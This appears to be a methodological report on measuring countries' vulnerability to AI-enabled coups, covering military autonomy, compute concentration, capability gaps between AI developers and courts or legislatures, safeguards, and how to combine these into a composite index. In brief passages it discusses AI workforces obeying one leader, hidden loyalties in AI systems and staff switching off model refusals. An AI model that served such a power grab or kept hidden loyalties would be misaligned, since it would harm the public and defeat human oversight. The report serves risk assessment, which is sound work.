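As of September 2025, no binding international rules dealt specifically with military AI, according to SIPRI's *Map of Practices* (2025), so limits on domestic use have to come from national law or from the machines' design. A technical limit might be software that won't arm a weapon inside the country until a court supplies a code. Such a lock doesn't count as a limit if the ministry can remove it with a software update.

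### Recording what nobody outside knows

Secrecy affects these indicators even more than those for civilian systems. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons it has reviewed under its directive on autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), and many governments publish no such policy.

As on the civilian coding sheet, missing evidence should be coded "unknown", but here the assessor should add the lowest and highest scores that the evidence allows. It helps to distinguish a government that refused to answer from one that nobody has studied. The 82 countries without documented surveillance tools in Feldstein's index are unknowns, and some of them probably have such tools, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as having none. Scoring every unknown as 2 would also be a mistake, because poor countries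 with few reporters would then look the most automated. SIPRI's team tried to find three independent sources for each weapon and graded how reliable the information was, and both practices are worth copying.

### Scoring the United States

The United States is a good test case because it publishes more about its military than most countries. These scores are a provisional reading of the public evidence:

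| Indicator | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Staff needed | Unknown | 0–1 |
| Separate authorisations | 2 | 2 |
| Legal or technical limits | 1 | 1–2 |

The staffing score is unknown because the Pentagon doesn't disclose enough about its weapons. The documented autonomous weapons mostly defend ships, vehicles and bases, which suggests a score of 0. A score of 2 would require large numbers of armed robots able to control city streets, and the government could hardly hide them.

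The authorisation score is 2 because the Insurrection Act lets the president send troops to put down unrest without a vote in Congress, and he can dismiss the defence secretary and the generals who relay the order. Presidents have long had these powers without a military takeover, partly because soldiers can refuse illegal orders. Their ability to refuse works as an unofficial extra authorisation, which would weaken if the staff ratio fell. The country also has many independent commands, since state and local police answer to governors, mayors and sheriffs. Governors also command the National Guard unless the president takes control of it.

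The score for limits is 1 because the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of federal troops to enforce the law, but no known rule requires an outside body to unlock weapons for domestic use. An assessor who thinks the Insurrection Act's exceptions are too broad for the restriction to count would score it 2.

The assessor should rescore the country when the Pentagon issues a revised directive or Congress establishes the Autonomous Warfare Command. The authorisation score is already at its maximum, so a change in who controls the drones would appear only in the staff ratio and the number of independent commands.

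## Measuring who has access to frontier AI and computing power

A government that replaces soldiers or clerks with AI depends on whoever controls the AI. An assessor therefore needs to know who can use frontier AI, the most capable systems available at a given time, and who controls compute, the specialised hardware used to train and run them.

National access means whether anyone in a country can use or build frontier AI, and internal concentration means how few people there control it. The United States has the best national access in the world, but it could also have very high concentration if a handful of executives and officials decide who uses the strongest systems. Concentration matters more for seizures of power, because AI gives plotters less of an advantage if courts, legislators and rivals have it too. However, most of the available data cover national access.

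### Compute by country

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes much of the public data on computing power. It usually measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that could do as many calculations per second as the chips being measured. The unit ignores differences in memory and software, so it is only a rough guide to what the chips can do.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes 500 systems built since 2019 and puts the United States at about 75 percent of their total performance and China at 15 percent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and its Chinese entries were anonymised and rounded. Epoch AI has since retired it, now under the name *GPU clusters*, in favour of records of individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent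 of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Models are even more concentrated than chips. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examined nine cloud companies with about 70 percent of the world market and counted their "cloud regions", which are clusters of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, 24 of which had the hardware for training AI models. The Decoder gives 32 countries and reports that US companies ran 87 of the AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6.

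| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location | 75% | 15% |
| AI compute since 2022, by destination | 72% | 10% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by the operator's nationality | 66% | 30% |

China's share is much higher in the last row partly because that row counts small and huge regions equally. It also counts regions abroad under the company that runs them.

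The figures for China are uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two separate methods, but describes the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

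For coup forecasting, the bigger problem is that about 160 countries would score zero on the cloud measure. They probably include most of those at high risk of ordinary coups, which would then all get the same score. The data also age quickly. Epoch's page *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a record-holding site would have less than half the capacity of the largest site a year later.

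### Location, ownership and legal control

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three questions about a country's compute: how much is on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. For assessing coup risk, it matters as much who can lawfully tell a data centre's operator what to do.

Oracle, an American company, has a data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, its tenants are probably Chinese. Several parties could therefore affect what happens there:

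| Party | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Indonesian government | Cut the power, occupy the building or change the law |
| Oracle | Close a customer's account, probably from abroad |
| US government | Put pressure on Oracle or refuse licences for chips |
| Tenant | Use the chips until one of the others intervenes |

Counting by location assigns the site to Indonesia, and counting by ownership assigns it to the United States, but neither method assigns any of it to China. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concern. The US government had not yet issued its rule on rented compute, so official pressure can matter even without legal power.

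If an Indonesian president wanted the Batam chips for an illegal surveillance programme, he could send soldiers to the building, but they would still need working accounts, software and engineers. Oracle could therefore act as an outside check by refusing to help. If Oracle and the US government supported him instead, Indonesian courts might have little chance of finding out how he was using the chips. Foreign ownership can make a seizure of power harder or easier, so an assessor shouldn't score it as a safeguard or a danger by default.

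Foreign control of data centres is common enough to matter in many countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building a data centre locally doesn't guarantee digital sovereignty if a foreign company runs it. The paper's dataset records each operator's nationality, which an assessor can use to fill in the ownership column.

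Legal control can also extend to data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American investigators demand data from American companies wherever it is stored. In June 2025, Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that it could not guarantee protection from US authorities, even for data stored in France, according to CipherTalk's blog post *Sovereign Compute*. US technology companies now sell "sovereign AI" packages to governments worried about this. Stanford HAI finds that these packages can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often rearrange a country's dependencies.

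### What the US chip rules add

An assessor can also code national access from US export rules, which determine which countries and companies can get advanced chips without a licence. The Commerce Department changed these rules on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies remote access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. The same limit applies to remote access by companies based in Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

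The rule also covers some chips already installed. An operator may need permission to start renting them to a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now generally need licences too, with exceptions that include some American buyers and preapproved entities.

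The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk notes that the rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos to show, and that the government may interpret this exemption broadly. An assessor should therefore record the legal status of a country's access on a stated date, separately from the number of chips it receives.

The rule also abolished an export control on the weights of advanced AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The Biden administration had introduced the control in January 2025 as part of a policy that the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce.

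### Access without domestic compute

A country with no AI data centres can still use AI through rented chips, a company's online service or weights that anyone can download.

| Route | Who can cut off access | Can the user remove the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | The cloud company, or a government with power over it | Yes, if the user has the weights |
| Company-run model | The company, or a government with power over it | Usually not |
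| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Nobody abroad, once the user has downloaded it | Yes |

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute and a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, of its compute in clusters suitable for training the most advanced models. That is about what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Most of the overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants are in the Malaysian state of Johor, so counting chips by location understates China's access and overstates Malaysia's.

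A ruler who uses a company-run model for something illegal risks having the company notice and close the account. If the ruler runs an open-weight model instead, no outside company sees the requests. The ruler's opponents can download it too, so open models reduce one side's exclusive advantage but make misuse harder to stop. Running many copies still takes hardware, which favours a government over a newspaper.

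A company's advantage depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, based on a combined index of benchmark scores. That estimate is more than a year old, and a general index may not reflect longer lags in particular skills, such as hacking. It also compares only released models. If a company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and open models match it three months after that, people who rely on open models are seven months behind the company's staff.

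Some models are never released to the public. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in 2026, it gave access for defensive security work to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. This gave organisations that run important software time to fix weaknesses before hackers had comparable tools. But Anthropic chose the partners without an agreed public standard for who should be protected first.

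### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²,

where each *s* is one company's share, written as a fraction. If three companies have 70, 20 and 10 percent, the HHI is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If four companies have 25 percent each, it is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. A single company with everything scores 1. Squaring gives extra weight to the largest shares, so the dominant company supplies 0.49 of the 0.54 in the first case.

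Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture. The unequal market has three companies but is as concentrated as a market with 1.9 equal-sized ones.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American AI developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Squared share |
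|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

The HHI is 0.22, the same as if about 4.5 companies had equal shares. Given Epoch's uncertainty ranges, it could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.28. It covers only these five companies and no Chinese developers. The five probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so the HHI for the whole market would be lower.

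Counting owners instead gives a different result, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The HHI for owners is therefore at least 0.71² / 5, or 0.10. The exact figure depends on how the 71 percent divides among the five and who owns the rest.

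Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google uses some of its own compute and rents some to outside customers. Google is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers. If an assessor assumed that Google could control all the compute Anthropic uses and added Anthropic's share to Google DeepMind's, the HHI for the five developers would rise from 0.22 to 0.32. An HHI of 0.32 is too high as a best estimate because Amazon also supplies Anthropic, but the result depends heavily on whether the assessor counts the users of compute or the companies that could cut them off.

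### What the index misses

The HHI treats each company as a single unit, so it can't show how many people inside it control its systems. Four companies with equal shares score 0.25 whether each chief executive can change a model's instructions alone or needs approval from a board and a separate security team. Five departments that each buy their own AI aren't independent if one office manages all their accounts, just as rival security forces aren't independent if one office updates all their robots.

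Emergency powers can also suddenly change who controls computing power. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to put certain government contracts ahead of other work. That is far short of owning their computers, but a broader power elsewhere might let a leader take over private data centres. If one leader can lawfully direct all four equal companies, the HHI based on control is 1, while the HHI based on ownership is still 0.25.

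Companies now hold most AI compute. Epoch AI found that the private share of capacity in its cluster dataset rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. A president who wanted to use that compute in a power grab would need company executives to cooperate, either willingly or because a law compels them. The assessor should therefore read the country's emergency laws and record who can declare an emergency, whether parliament or a court can end it, and whether the powers extend to data centres and AI services.

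Compute shares also don't show who has access to a model's weights. A few engineers able to copy the weights could take a frontier model without taking any chips. They would still need hardware to run it at scale, but far less than it took to train it. For each leading developer, the assessor should try to find out how many people can copy the weights, whether any of them can do so alone, and whether somebody outside their team reviews the access logs.

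### A capability-gap indicator

What matters most for a seizure of power is how much better one group's AI is than the AI available to people who could expose or stop it. This capability gap can be measured in months:

gap = today's date − the date when the group first had a system as good as the best one the other side can use now.

Suppose a company's best internal system solves 80 percent of the tasks in a hacking test. The assessor finds the best score every other party can get with the systems it is allowed to use, then checks when the company's own systems first reached that score.

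| Other party | Its best score | When the company first reached it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival company | 75% | 1 month ago | 1 month |
| Parliament's security staff | 50% | 10 months ago | 10 months |
| National newspaper | 40% | 14 months ago | 14 months |
| Courts | 20% | 22 months ago | 22 months |

The assessor should publish all four gaps. The rival might detect an attack that the company launched, but it cannot order an investigation. A court could order one but might need the rival's help to understand what happened. The assessor should also publish the test scores with the gaps, because a ten-month lead may be minor when progress is slow but decisive when it is fast.

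A group can also have an advantage when everyone uses the same model. If the public version refuses hacking requests but staff can switch the refusals off, the assessor has to test both versions. Compute matters too. Epoch notes that with a million H100-equivalents, a developer could run dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A legislator with one account on that developer's best model would have no capability gap under the formula, but could do only a tiny fraction of the work the developer could.

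The group doesn't have to be an AI company or have compute in its own country. A foreign government or company could give a president's security service a system that nobody else in the country can use. National access might then look very poor even though the capability gap between the president and parliament is large.

### Evidence needed to score the gap

Scoring the gap for a country would take:

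1. The group's results, with dates, on tests of skills relevant to a power grab, such as hacking, planning and persuasion. They must include systems it hasn't released.
2. Results on the same tests for the versions that courts, legislators, rivals and journalists can use, with the same safeguards and usage limits that they face.
3. A list of who has access to restricted models, for what purposes, and who can add or remove users.
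4. An estimate of the compute that each side can devote to its tasks.
5. Evidence of what each institution actually uses. A court that may buy a model but has no budget or trained staff for it should not get credit for having it.

Developers and government testing bodies hold most of the evidence on unreleased systems. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, which shows that outsiders can examine a restricted model. To calculate an access gap in months, an assessor would also need scores for earlier internal systems. Procurement records and short interviews could provide much of the evidence on access at courts, parliaments and newspapers.

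The gap can be scored separately for each party, on the same 0-to-2 scale as the indicators for security forces. A reasonable start is 0 for a gap under three months, 1 for three to twelve months and 2 for more than a year. The assessor should set these cut-offs before seeing the results. If a company won't disclose when it first used a system internally, the release date gives only the shortest possible gap, so the score should be "unknown", with a range from the score for that gap up to 2.

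The gap between Anthropic and Google would have been small for the defensive work that Google's access to Mythos allowed. Google was also a rival developer, so the partner programme let at least one competitor examine the model. The partners named above include no court, parliament or news organisation, so an assessor would have to ask those institutions what they could use at the time before scoring them.

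## Combining the measures into a vulnerability index

Scoring a country's government, security forces and access to frontier AI produces dozens of figures. A composite index scales, weights and combines them into a single score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), sets out ten steps for building one, from defining the concept to presenting the results.

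The OECD also describes a long dispute over whether to combine indicators at all. Supporters believe that a summary number can reflect something real and gets attention from journalists and policymakers. Opponents would publish only the separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. They have a good case here, since there have been no AI-enabled coups to test the weights against. A single score can still help an assessor decide which of 190 countries to study closely, as long as the separate indicators appear beside it.

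### What the score means

The index runs from 0 to 1. A higher score means conditions in the country would make it easier for a small group to take or keep power illegally with the help of AI, if the group tried.

The score is not a probability, so a country that scores 0.66 doesn't have a 66 percent chance of a coup, and a country at 0.6 isn't twice as likely to have one as a country at 0.3. The index also leaves out whether anybody wants to seize power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* similarly distinguishes between gaining an unequal advantage from AI and using it to disempower other people, and the index covers only the advantage.

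### Three parts

| Part | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Main indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI could do almost none of the work of seizing power | AI could do most of it | Staff needed for domestic force, dependence of government offices on AI, best AI system the group could use |
| Concentration | Many independent people control the AI | A handful do | Independent commands, market concentration by control, capability gap |
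| Weakness of safeguards | Outsiders could discover misuse and stop it | Nobody could | Courts, legislature, audit, rules on force at home, separated authority over AI systems |

The index's components cover the three risk factors that Forethought describes. Exclusive access to AI capabilities raises concentration, and an AI workforce that obeys one leader raises both capability and concentration. Hidden loyalties in AI systems are the hardest to score because an assessor can usually record only whether anyone is checking for them.

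Each indicator should go into only one part of the index. For example, the number of separate authorisations needed to use force at home could fit under concentration or safeguards, but counting it under both would double its weight.

The assessor should also score each group separately. Suppose a president could use only limited AI (0.2) but controls nearly all of it (0.9), while a company's executives have excellent AI (0.9) but share control of it with many others (0.3). With safeguards at 0.5 for both groups, the geometric mean, a kind of average explained below, gives 0.45 for the president and 0.51 for the executives. Taking the higher score on each part gives 0.74, but neither group has both excellent AI and nearly complete control of it. The country's score should be that of its most dangerous group, here 0.51.

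### Scoring the safeguards

| Safeguard | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Have ruled against a recent leader, who complied | Can hear such cases but haven't ruled against a leader | Can't hear such cases, or leaders ignore the rulings |
| Legislature | Can meet without the leader's consent and end an emergency | Can do one of these | Can do neither |
| Audit | An outside body inspects AI in the security services and inside AI companies | It inspects one of these | It inspects neither |
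| Force at home | A law and a technical lock limit it | One of the two | Neither |
| Authority over AI systems | Changing a system's instructions needs approval from a body the leader doesn't control | It needs two officials who answer to the leader | One person can do it |

The audit row includes companies because some powerful AI is never released to the public. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), governments know little about the systems that developers use internally, and this raises the risk of a coup by letting plotters act quickly and in secret.

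South Korea would score 0 on the first two rows because of how its legislature and Constitutional Court responded to President Yoon's martial law. If the assessor had no evidence on the other three rows, the average could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. A country's safeguard score can therefore be very uncertain even after its institutions pass a severe test, if that test didn't involve AI.

V-Dem's expert ratings can help assess courts and legislatures. For rules on AI, the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) reviews policies and practices in 80 countries, and the *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) includes a group of AI governance indicators for 40. Both leave out most countries. An assessor would also have to read the policies themselves, since a country can regulate companies' use of AI thoroughly without limiting how its president may use it.

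### Keeping coup forecasts outside the index

The forecasts for coups and self-coups belong beside the index, not in it. They are probabilities of events, so averaging a 4 percent annual risk with a score of 0.66 would produce a meaningless number. Forecasters can also test them against hundreds of past attempts, and mixing them with untested scores would hide which part of the result had evidence behind it.

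Many coup models use the same information as the index's safeguards part. For example, EIFO, the Danish state's export and investment fund, estimates the risk to regimes partly from the strength of their political institutions (*De mest risikable politiske regimer i 2025*, "The riskiest political regimes in 2025"). Adding its score to the index would count weak institutions twice.

Finally, the two kinds of risk can point in opposite directions, and an average would hide this. The hypothetical presidential democracy and military regime from the earlier comparison might look like this, with index scores taken from the worked example below:

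| | Coup attempt, per year | Self-coup attempt, per year | Vulnerability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential democracy | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.42 |
| Military regime | 3.7% | 0.3% | 0.34 |

The military regime faces a much higher risk of a coup by its officers today, but the democracy meets more of the conditions for a seizure of power that uses AI.

### Missing data

The OECD distinguishes data that are missing by chance from data that are missing because of their own values, as when people with high incomes don't report them. Data on secret military AI are missing for the second reason. No statistical test can detect this pattern, and most methods of filling gaps assume it is absent. Estimating a secretive government's score from similar but more open countries would therefore probably make that government look safer than it is.

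Leaving out a missing indicator and averaging the rest also fills the gap with a guess, although it seems more neutral. The INFORM Risk Index, which rates the risk of humanitarian crises in 191 countries, uses this method. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, give the example of Luxembourg, which has no figure for adult literacy. Averaging its other communication indicators implies a literacy rate of 95 percent, the same as Malaysia's.

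With only three parts, the effect can be large. A country might have concentration and weakness both at 0.9 and a true capability of 0.05. If nobody has measured its capability, averaging the other two parts gives 0.9, which would probably put the country at the top of the list. The geometric mean of all three parts is 0.34.

INFORM's team sometimes fills in missing data with zeros, for instance where a population isn't exposed to Ebola. That is reasonable for a disease with a known range, but missing data on armed robots rarely means that a country has none. The assessor should use both the lowest and highest scores recorded for each unknown in every later step.

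### Rescaling

The indicators come in different units, such as staff ratios, months and codes from 0 to 2. Fixed anchors, such as "no staff needed" for 1, can put them on a common scale from 0 to 1. The IMF's method of giving the lowest country 0 and the highest 1 would be misleading here, because the country with the most capable AI would score 1 even if its AI could do little to help a coup.

Fixed anchors also keep scores comparable over time, which matters because the LSE students found that rapid shifts in a country's conditions predict coups more reliably than long-run levels alone. If the anchors moved every year, a country's score could change even when its conditions had not.

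Dividing the 0-to-2 codes by two is simple, but it assumes that the step from 0 to 1 matters as much as the step from 1 to 2. Where the underlying number exists, the assessor should use it instead. In the earlier example of the guarded building, the three staff ratios were 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15. Subtracting them from 1 gives capability scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.85, while the codes would give 0, 0.5 and 1. The INFORM team had the same problem with its conflict ratings and wrote a table that assigns a score to each combination of codes.

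### Adding or multiplying

The assessor can now average the indicators within each part and combine the three parts. The arithmetic mean adds them, and the geometric mean multiplies them:

arithmetic mean = (*c* + *k* + *w*) / 3

geometric mean = (*c* × *k* × *w*)^(1/3),

where *c* is capability, *k* is concentration and *w* is weakness of safeguards. For three invented countries, the results are:

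| Country | Capability | Concentration | Weakness | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

Country B ranks first either way, but A and C change places. Country A has advanced AI and good safeguards, while Country C has a narrow ruling group, weak courts and almost no AI.

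The arithmetic mean lets a high score on one part fully offset a low score on another. C's lack of AI lowers its score by the same number of points whether its safeguards are strong or weak. With the geometric mean, a low score is harder to offset the closer it gets to zero, and a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. In the OECD's illustration, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

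The geometric mean suits this index better, because without any AI there can be no AI-enabled coup. The Joint Research Centre similarly argues that a hazard, however severe, creates no disaster risk if nobody is exposed to it. The argument is weaker for the other two parts, concentration and weakness. A large group can still conspire, and a president can defy a court, so the assessor should never score either part at exactly zero.

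However, the geometric mean can give little warning of a rapid rise in vulnerability. C scores low only because it lacks AI, which a foreign supplier could provide within months. If its capability rose to 0.5, its score would jump from 0.34 to 0.74, above B's. The assessor should therefore also publish the score that each low-capability country would have if its capability rose to 0.5.

The rule also affects how much a government's index score improves after reform. If C strengthened its safeguards enough to lower that score from 0.9 to 0.6, its arithmetic mean would fall by 0.10 but its geometric mean by only 0.04. The OECD notes that geometric means give countries more reason to raise their lowest scores, but that helps only when high scores are good. In a vulnerability index, high scores are bad, so a geometric mean gives countries more reason to lower scores that are already low than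 to fix their worst weaknesses.

Two technical choices matter almost as much as the rule itself. To avoid zeros, INFORM's developers add 1 to every score on their ten-point scale before taking geometric means. Adding the equivalent here, 0.1, to each part makes A and C tie exactly at 0.53. With the smaller constant that Lagüera González and Smallenbroek suggest, equivalent to 0.01, A scores 0.43 and C scores 0.37.

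INFORM's developers also reverse their scores before taking geometric means, then reverse the result, so that a single high danger counts for more. An assessor who copied this for the three parts would calculate

1 − [(1 − *c*) × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *w*)]^(1/3),

which gives A 0.64, B 0.77 and C 0.79. Country C, which has almost no AI, would now rank first. The reversed version makes sense when any one danger is enough to cause harm, as with floods and earthquakes. It is wrong for conditions that a plotter needs all at once.

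### Changing the weights

So far each part of the index has counted equally. The OECD calls all weights value judgements, including equal ones, and uses a UN index of technological achievement to show how much they can change a country's rank. South Korea ranked fifth among 23 countries with equal weights and second when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs. With the same change, the Netherlands fell from sixth to eleventh.

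Giving every indicator equal weight can also give the parts of the index unequal weight. If capability had ten indicators and safeguards had five, averaging all fifteen together would give capability twice the influence of safeguards. Averaging within each part first prevents this.

In the table below, the weight on capability varies and the other two parts share the rest equally:

| Weight on capability | Arithmetic: A, B, C | Geometric: A, B, C |
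|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.42, 0.76, 0.73 | 0.36, 0.73, 0.50 |
| 33% | 0.50, 0.70, 0.62 | 0.42, 0.66, 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.60, 0.63, 0.48 | 0.50, 0.58, 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.66, 0.58, 0.39 | 0.57, 0.54, 0.16 |

When AI capability has a weight of 20 percent, C ranks above A under both rules. At 60 percent, A ranks first under both. Someone who thinks AI capability matters most will therefore rank A as the most vulnerable country, while someone who cares mainly about institutions will rank it as the least vulnerable.

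To choose weights, the assessor could ask a panel of experts to divide 100 points among the parts. The OECD finds that this works for up to 10 or 12 indicators, but warns that experts may give more points to whatever seems urgent than to what matters most. The experts also need to know that, in both kinds of mean, a weight sets how much a rise in one part makes up for a fall in another. With equal weights, a rise of 0.3 in capability cancels a fall of 0.3 in weakness under an arithmetic mean, while doubling capability cancels halving weakness under a geometric mean. Experts who reject these trade-offs should reconsider the weights or the rule for combining the parts.

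### Publishing ranges

A range shows readers which differences between countries are real. Suppose the evidence leaves one score uncertain for each country:

| Country | Uncertain score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Concentration, 0.3–0.6 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.48 |
| B | Capability, 0.3–0.5 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.60–0.71 |
| C | Capability, 0.05–0.25 | 0.62–0.68 | 0.34–0.59 |

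Under the geometric mean, B ranks first whatever the true values are, but the order of A and C is uncertain. Under the arithmetic mean, A is clearly last and the order of B and C is uncertain. Small errors change a geometric mean most when they affect scores near the bottom of the scale. With the other scores as in the first example, C overtakes A if C's capability score exceeds 0.09, and no available evidence could distinguish 0.05 from 0.09.

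The assessor should therefore publish broad classes, such as low, medium and high, and give a country two classes when its range crosses a boundary. Ranking countries by the middle of their ranges would suggest more precision than the data have.

### How INFORM holds up

INFORM is a useful comparison because it also has three parts (hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity) and has a published audit. It combines 74 indicators and sorts countries into five risk classes. The developers invited auditors from the JRC, who weren't independent because the JRC belongs to the European Commission, which helps run INFORM.

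Lagüera González and Smallenbroek recalculated the 2024 index 5,000 times, using different ways of filling gaps in the data and varying each weight by up to 25 percent either way. Of the 191 countries, only nine had scores that varied by more than one point out of ten, and 17 most often fell in a different class from the published one. They concluded that the index was robust.

That conclusion doesn't cover the choice between the geometric and arithmetic means, because the only change they made to the rule for combining parts was to use a smaller constant in the geometric mean. In the example above, varying the weights by 25 percent would leave B first in every case. It would put C above A in about one case in eight with the geometric mean, and in almost every case with the arithmetic mean.

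The audit also found weaknesses that an AI index would probably share. INFORM's natural hazards have little to do with each other, since landlocked countries have no coastal floods and many countries have no earthquakes. Averaging them loses much of the information. Japan has the highest natural hazard score, at 8.3, although it scores above 9 on four of the seven hazards. Data on earthquakes, cyclones and coastal floods have almost no connection to the final index. Averaging indicators of AI capability could cause the same problem. A country with an automated benefits system but no armed robots would look moderately capable of both. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek suggest adding up only a country's three highest hazards, and an assessor could similarly use only its one or two strongest capabilities.

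They also discourage using other composite indices as inputs, because developers can't control what goes into them and may count the same facts twice. INFORM includes four, among them the Human Development Index. This advice is another reason to leave coup scores and government AI readiness indices out of the calculation.

INFORM's practice of publishing a separate score for the reliability of each country's data is worth copying. The score falls when figures are missing or old, or when the country is at war. A similar score would show whether a country looks safe because it has safeguards or because little data has been collected on it.

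### Existing proposals

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes an index of how AI shifts power between groups such as technology companies, governments and the public. The index has no scores yet, and the plan is to settle its indicators through repeated, anonymous rounds of expert opinion. The proposal's most useful idea for coup assessment is to measure how hard it is for one party to influence another and how much the other would lose by refusing, neither of which can be measured by counting chips. An assessor could apply the idea to officials by asking what would happen to a minister who refused an order and how quickly AI could do the work instead.

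Snell, Mohamed and colleagues published a pilot index of 27 countries in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*. It covers five ways AI might push a country towards authoritarian rule: inequality, a polluted information environment, splits among elites, a weakened state and polarisation. Higher scores are better, and they range from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark. The top ten countries are all liberal democracies.

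This ranking may depend more on democracy than on AI, because 88 of the 117 indicators measure the health of a country's democracy and only 29 concern AI. Snell and colleagues deliberately chose this balance so that authoritarian states would lose more points at the same level of AI, but it makes AI's contribution hard to see. One simple check would be to remove the 29 AI indicators and count how many countries change rank.

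Their results also confirm how much the combining rule matters. The ranking was almost always stable when they changed how they filled gaps in the data, rescaled it and weighted it, but not when they replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean. With the geometric mean, New Zealand dropped from 10th to 19th because of its relatively weak score on polarisation. High scores are good in their index, so the geometric mean penalises any single weakness, as the reversed geometric mean does in a vulnerability index.

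Gaps in the data are another concern. Snell and colleagues drop missing indicators from a country's average, which they acknowledge as a limitation because it can favour governments that disclose little.

The largest omission for assessing coups is AI inside the executive branch, which Snell and colleagues discuss but haven't yet found a way to measure. An assessor could start to measure it with the staff ratios and coding sheets for government offices and security forces, but would have to fill them in for each country.

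## Testing the index and acting on its scores

Nobody can check a vulnerability index against AI-enabled coups, because there haven't been any. An assessor can still run four tests. Passing all four wouldn't show that the scores predict coups, but failing one would be a good reason to change the index or stop publishing it.

### Independent coders

Two teams independently score the same countries from the same documents, then compare their results. Cohen's kappa, the measure suggested for the coding sheets, can look tolerable even when the teams agree on scores little more often than chance. Suppose each team codes 100 items. Both mark the same 70 as unknown and give the same score to 12 of the other 30, so they agree on 82 items. If each team spreads its 30 scores evenly over 0, 1 and 2, kappa is 0.63. But on the 30 scored items they agree only 40 percent of the time, and guessing would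 give 33 percent. The assessor should therefore also calculate agreement on the scored items alone.

The teams could also agree on most codes but still put a country in different classes, such as low and high. The index would then depend too much on a few disputed codes to support any classes.

### Blind expert rankings

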